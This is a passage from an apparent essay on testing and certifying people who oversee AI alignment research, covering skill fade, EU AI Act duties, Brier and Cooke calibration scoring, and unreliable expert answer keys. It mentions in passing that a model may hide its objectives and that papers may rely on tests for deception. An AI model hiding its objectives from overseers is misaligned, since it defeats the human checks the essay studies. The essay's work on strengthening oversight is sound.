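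Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, and the study doesn't show that three landings are enough. Gan and Gan also cite research suggesting that unused skills fade faster in mental tasks, and in tasks that require accuracy, than in physical ones. Reviewing research is a mental task that requires accuracy, so overseers might need more practice than pilots.

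A rule about recent practice can also count the wrong thing. The pilots' rule requires a set number of landings but no set amount of manual flying. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation keep up their manual skills, and that it was poorly equipped to find out how often they fly manually. Similarly, an overseer who approved 200 papers last quarter with an AI reviewer has plenty of recent experience but may not have judged a paper alone.

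A rule for overseers should therefore count reviews done without AI. If it copied the reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter, and each review took an hour, an overseer would review about 56 papers a quarter this way. That would take about 11% of a full-time job, and the company would still get the reviews. Someone returning after a long break could first review papers alongside a certified overseer, without the power to approve them.

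### Doctors who had used AI to find polyps

A 2025 study of colonoscopy is the closest evidence on whether experts lose unaided skill after working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at several centres before and after those centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided procedures before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

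Those percentages are shares of all patients, including the many who had no adenoma to find, so they don't tell an examiner how often the doctors found adenomas in patients who had them. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors found them in 71% of affected patients before and 56% after, a serious loss of skill. But if only 31.5% of the later patients had adenomas, the doctors could have found them in 71% of affected patients both times. The later share might have been lower if doctors tended to use the AI for higher-risk patients, leaving lower-risk ones for the procedures without it.

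Gan and Gan also point out that the doctors' effort or other conditions might have changed. Someone who expects the AI to be available for most patients may look less carefully when it isn't, without having lost the skill. A withheld-assistance exam could help separate these explanations, because every candidate would see the same cases and have a reason to try hard. If doctors who had used AI did worse than similar doctors who hadn't, lost skill would be the more likely cause.

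The doctors had learned to find adenomas before they began using AI. Rapidly trained overseers would have used AI from the start and might have less unaided skill to lose, so although the study supports retesting certified overseers, it doesn't show how quickly their skill would fade.

### What AI rules and credentials require

Regulators have started to require competent human oversight of AI without specifying how to test for competence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight requires organisations to assign people to the role and train them for it. They list who is qualified as one of the questions still to be answered.

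The European Union's AI Act is the main example. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to their own tendency to defer to it, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan note, the Act doesn't specify how to maintain this competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that people still have it when the AI is unavailable.

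These duties are not yet in force. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for a separate list in the Act's first annex will apply from 2 August 2028. Bauer does not name reviewing alignment research as a high-risk use, so the duties may not cover alignment overseers even then.

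Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators will be able to observe only procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained someone. Such procedure would be weak evidence of competence. In one trial Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help came from deferring to the AI.

Bauer's alternative to verification is a financial pledge: a firm that sells human oversight promises to pay if it fails. For the client to be fully compensated on average, the pledge has to be at least

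value at stake ÷ chance of proving the failure

If a client can prove half of all failures, the firm has to pledge twice the value at stake. In Bauer's model, failures are harder to prove when the checker relies on the same AI model as the system it checks. If that reduced the share of failures the client can prove from 50% to 30%, the firm would have to pledge 3.3 times the value. A firm willing to make such a pledge presumably trusts its staff.

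This could work for a contract dispute, but it suits alignment poorly. A payment can't undo the harm from a failed safety assessment, and no firm can credibly pledge more than it could pay. Bauer also assumes that clients and regulators can't verify the human's ability directly, but an exam or planted flaws would let them do so at least partly.

Credentials for people who audit AI systems already exist, but they don't test independent judgment. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, launched one in 2025 with multiple-choice questions on AI governance, operations and auditing techniques. An overseer may need to know these subjects, but such questions can't measure how many flawed papers she would catch unaided or how many sound ones she would reject.

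## Calibration checks and questions on which experts disagree

An overseer will often be unsure whether a paper is sound. She can decide alone or refer it to a specialist, which takes scarce time but may prevent a mistake. If a specialist would need 10 hours to settle the question and correcting a mistaken approval would take 100 hours, referral is worthwhile when the chance that her approval is wrong exceeds 10%. She should refer the paper at a much lower chance of error if the mistake could contribute to the release of a dangerous model.

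An overseer can follow a rule for referring doubtful verdicts only if she knows roughly how likely she is to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated overseer who is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts will get about 10 of them wrong. An overconfident one might get 30 wrong and refer none.

### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, which Trattner includes among the measures for a fact-checking trial, compares each stated probability with what happened:

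Brier score = average of (stated chance of being right − result)²

The result is coded as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Take two reviewers who are each right about 70% of papers. One always says she is 95% sure, so her score is

(0.7 × 0.05²) + (0.3 × 0.95²) = 0.27

The other always says 70%, and scores

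(0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21

The overconfident reviewer would have scored better by saying 50% every time. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time and can't tell which of her verdicts are doubtful gets her best expected score by saying 70%. Candidates therefore gain nothing by overstating or understating their confidence.

The reviewer who always says 70% is well calibrated, but she can't choose which papers to refer because she is equally sure of them all. A third reviewer is also right 70% of the time, but she says 90% for half of the papers and 50% for the other half, and is right at those rates. Her Brier score is 0.17. If she refers the doubtful half to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, 90% of the final verdicts will be right, compared with 80% if the reviewer who always says 70% refers a random half to the same specialist. Trattner warns that the Brier score mixes calibration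 with this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so an examiner should report the two separately.

An examiner should ask for the chance that the verdict is right and explain the scoring beforehand. As Trattner points out, a slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't automatically produce probabilities, even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

An exam of 80 papers can detect only large errors in confidence. If a candidate states 95% confidence on every paper and gets 56 right, her true accuracy is between about 59% and 80%, so she is clearly overconfident. If she states 90% confidence on 40 of the papers and gets 32 of those right, her true accuracy on them could be from 64% to 91%. That range includes 90%, so she may be well calibrated.

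### Calibration without detection

An overseer can be perfectly calibrated without catching any flawed papers. Suppose 10% of the papers in her queue are flawed, and she approves every paper with 90% confidence. She is right 90% of the time, and her Brier score is an excellent 0.09.

A second overseer catches 75% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. With the same queue, she gets 79.5% of verdicts right. If she honestly reports 79.5% confidence in every verdict, her Brier score is 0.16. A company that ranked its overseers by Brier score would prefer the one who never finds a flaw.

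An exam in which half the papers are flawed would expose the overseer who approves everything, because she would be right only half the time. It also helps to ask candidates how likely each paper is to be flawed instead of how sure they are of their verdicts. With the original queue, the candidate who catches 75% of flaws could then say 29% for the papers she finds suspicious and 3% for the rest. She would score 0.08, compared with 0.09 for a candidate who says 10% for every paper. Because this difference is so small, a certifying body shouldn't let good calibration make up for missed flaws.

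### Cooke's method

When nobody can measure a quantity, such as the damage a future invasive species will do, governments often ask experts to estimate it. Since the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke has tested such experts with questions that have known answers and given more weight to the estimates of those who do well. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes this method.

For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance it is below the middle one and a 95% chance it is below the highest. Some questions are the ones the client needs answered. The others are calibration questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn.

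If the expert's probabilities are right, about one true value in ten will fall outside her range. On ten questions, there would be a 7% chance of three or more falling outside, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind, but it also depends on how many true values fall above and below her middle estimates. The analyst multiplies it by a score for narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well with ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight.

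In one study of the American Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use. Cooke's method gave weight to only two of the experts. The group's combined accuracy score was 0.93 with those weights, compared with 0.04 when the analysts weighted all nine equally.

Experts are often overconfident. In 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another tracked experience and publications but not performance, so reputation was little help in finding the accurate experts. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and the answers don't predict performance in the expert's own field. A certifying body would therefore need questions from alignment research.

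Cooke's method applies to quantities, so it can't directly score a verdict that a paper is sound. But many verdicts depend on a quantity. In Anthropic's April experiment, for example, an overseer would have had to judge how much worse the AI agents' best method would work in coding than in mathematics. An examiner could show candidates the mathematics result from a similar unpublished experiment and ask them to estimate a range for the coding result. The examiner could then check the range against the actual result, without relying on anyone's opinion.

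### Whether calibration scores predict the real answers

Much of the early evidence for Cooke's method was circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. The comparison tested the weights on the same calibration questions used to set them, and scored the results with the same formula.

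A fairer test uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies, using about 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies because they produced narrower combined ranges. On accuracy alone, they did slightly worse than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5).

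Even this test used questions whose answers were easy to obtain. The client's own questions may be harder or different in kind, and their answers rarely become available. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later observed the quantities the client wanted to know in only 2 of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. An alignment exam would have the same weakness, because a candidate might estimate measurable results well and still be overconfident about whether a model is hiding its objectives.

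Experts also disagree about how many questions a calibration check needs. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is about nine months' work at an hour each.

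The defenders' best reply is that experts often differ by much more than 0.1. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panels varied far more than the shuffled ones, with odds of less than one in a million that this happened by chance. So a short test can pick out badly overconfident people, although it can't rank those in the middle.

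Related questions make a test less informative than its length suggests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge in attacks that year would get many of these questions wrong for the same reason. In three studies like this, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how the relationship between questions is modelled. In simulations with related questions, Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

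Twenty exam papers that all rely on the same test for deception would cause the same trouble. The examiner should take papers from different parts of the field and record which methods and assumptions they share, so that related mistakes don't count as separate ones.

### What an hour of training did for forecasters

Calibration may be one of the easier parts of an overseer's job to teach. The Good Judgment Project ran a large political forecasting competition and checked people's judgments over several years. Some forecasters took a short course in probability, which covered common biases and how to start from the frequency of similar past events.

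In 2016, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported on four years of these tournaments. The course took less than an hour, and people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than people who didn't. An earlier paper by Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The improvement is small, equivalent to the Brier score falling from 0.21 to between 0.19 and 0.20. But it took very little training and recurred from year to year. A course for overseers could easily include an hour of such training.

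The forecasters also soon learned whether they had been right, while an overseer who approves a safety assessment may not find out for years. Her training could provide that feedback through practice papers whose flaws are known. A course in probability wouldn't teach her to recognise a leak of test data, so it can improve how honestly she reports her doubts more than how often she detects flaws.

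### Confidence after using AI

People trained by an AI might come to overrate their own judgment. The best-known experiments on AI and self-assessment are by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT to help them answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. The AI alone averaged 13.7.

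They were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. An overseer this poor at recognizing its own errors would refer many sound verdicts and keep many mistaken ones.

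It is less clear that the AI caused the overconfidence. The second experiment had 452 participants, some of whom did not use AI, and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

| | Average number right (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated themselves by about the same amount. Koch (2026) reviews this work in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and says the gap between self-assessment and performance widens with AI, but these averages don't show that. In the first experiment, people using AI did overestimate themselves more than an earlier sample of people without it, according to a statistical model, but the two samples came from different studies.

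Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. The correlation between technical knowledge of AI and overestimation was 0.21, so knowledge explains about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimate themselves. That is too weak to use in selecting candidates, but it doesn't support the hope that people who know a lot about AI will judge themselves better.

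These people were estimating how well they had done with the AI's help. An overseer's certificate depends on how well she judges the work she does without it, and there is less evidence about that. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who practised with unrestricted AI did worse on a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline. Koch describes an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident without it. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

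Fluent explanations could make this worse. Koch also cites a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. An AI tutor that explains everything at length might therefore leave trainees overconfident.

A certifying body can measure this in its own course with little extra work. It could ask for a probability with every verdict in the unaided exam, then compare trainees taught by AI with the comparison group. It shouldn't let trainees decide when they are ready to be certified.

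### Where an answer key would come from

Calibration scores, like detection rates, require known correct answers. Examiners can get these from planted flaws or later experiments, but neither covers fuzzy tasks well. Examiners could instead ask experienced safety researchers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) showed how much these researchers disagree.

The study tested whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking one researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two people in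 the other pair.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterward. Agreement after discussion was 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but these were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, and about half of them came from one researcher.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. The estimate is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the comparison had to use scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

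An examiner could use the same procedure to find questions on which experts mostly agree. But the procedure discards close calls, so the exam would test candidates on clear cases and omit the ones where an overseer most needs good judgment.

Better procedures could probably prevent some disagreements, but not all. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 32% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal or hadn't known about earlier work, or both researchers had found the text confusing. More time should reduce these, since the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal at first. In another 44%, the researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading wouldn't settle those, and experiments could settle only some of the disagreements about results, not how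 much weight each quality deserves.

Judging a proposal is also different from judging a finished paper, and nobody has measured how much researchers' agreement differs between the two. Researchers might agree more about whether a finished paper is sound, because they can check its data and code, but less about whether its result is evidence about more capable models.

AI can't yet supply the answer key instead. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models did about as well as chance. Even a later model that matched the researchers perfectly would still be reproducing their opinions.

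### What a faulty key does to scores

Agreement puts a rough limit on how accurate an expert key could be. Suppose each question has a right answer, and two researchers each have the same chance p of finding it and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, while agreement of 53% implies only 62%. If researchers share mistakes, the true figures are lower, because they will agree on the wrong answer more often. The ten researchers came from two organisations, so they probably share some assumptions.

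Now suppose an exam's key is right about 85% of its papers. A candidate gets a mark when she and the key are both right, or when both are wrong, since there are only two possible verdicts. If her mistakes are unrelated to the key's,

expected score = (her accuracy × 0.85) + (her error rate × 0.15)

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 64% |

With a pass mark of 80%, the candidate who is right 90% of the time would fail more often than she passed. The faulty key also shrinks the gap between her and the weaker candidate from 20 points to 14. An examiner would need about 161 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, compared with about 59 if the key were perfect.

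If the examiner knew how often the key was wrong, she could allow for it when setting the pass mark. This correction fails when candidates share the key's mistakes. Suppose a candidate judges 70 of 100 papers correctly, and her 30 mistakes include all 15 of the key's. She gets marks for her 70 correct judgments and for the 15 mistakes she shares with the key, so she scores 85%, while the candidate who is right 90% of the time scores 78%. The less accurate candidate might have learned from the same papers as the experts who wrote the key, which a fast course could easily encourage.

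A faulty answer key also distorts calibration scores. A candidate who reports her true confidence of 90%, and is right 90% of the time, will appear to be right only 78% of the time and look overconfident. She could improve her Brier score by saying 78% instead, so the exam would in effect reward her for predicting what the experts think.

### What an examiner could test now

An examiner can already test whether candidates find flaws that aren't a matter of opinion, such as test data that has leaked into the training data, code that doesn't do what the paper describes, or a statistical test that can't support the conclusion. The examiner can also ask candidates for the probability that each verdict is correct and compare it with the result.

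Asking candidates to forecast experimental results is also practical. A candidate could read about a method that reduced sycophancy in one model and estimate how well it will work in another. The certifying body would then run the experiment, or use a recent one whose results aren't public. This tests part of a candidate's ability to judge whether a result will hold elsewhere, and the answer key stays reliable however much experts disagree. But it costs more than asking experts for their opinions, and it can't cover experiments too dangerous to run.

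The examiner can still use papers on which specialists disagree. She could have several specialists judge each paper separately, include some on which they split evenly, and mark only whether the candidate refers those papers. She should also include similar papers with settled answers and penalize needless referrals, so that a candidate can't do well by referring everything. If a candidate is 95% sure about a paper that divides the specialists, the examiner should read the candidate's reasons before marking her down, because the candidate may have noticed something the specialists missed.

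No exam can yet fairly mark a candidate on which research directions deserve support, what good behaviour in a test implies about a more capable model, or how likely a new model is to be safe given ten papers that share a theory. An examiner could check whether the candidate notices the shared theory, but has no reliable answer key for the probability she should reach. A certificate should list these questions as untested, so that a company can't treat skill at finding leaked test data as a qualification to approve a whole safety assessment.
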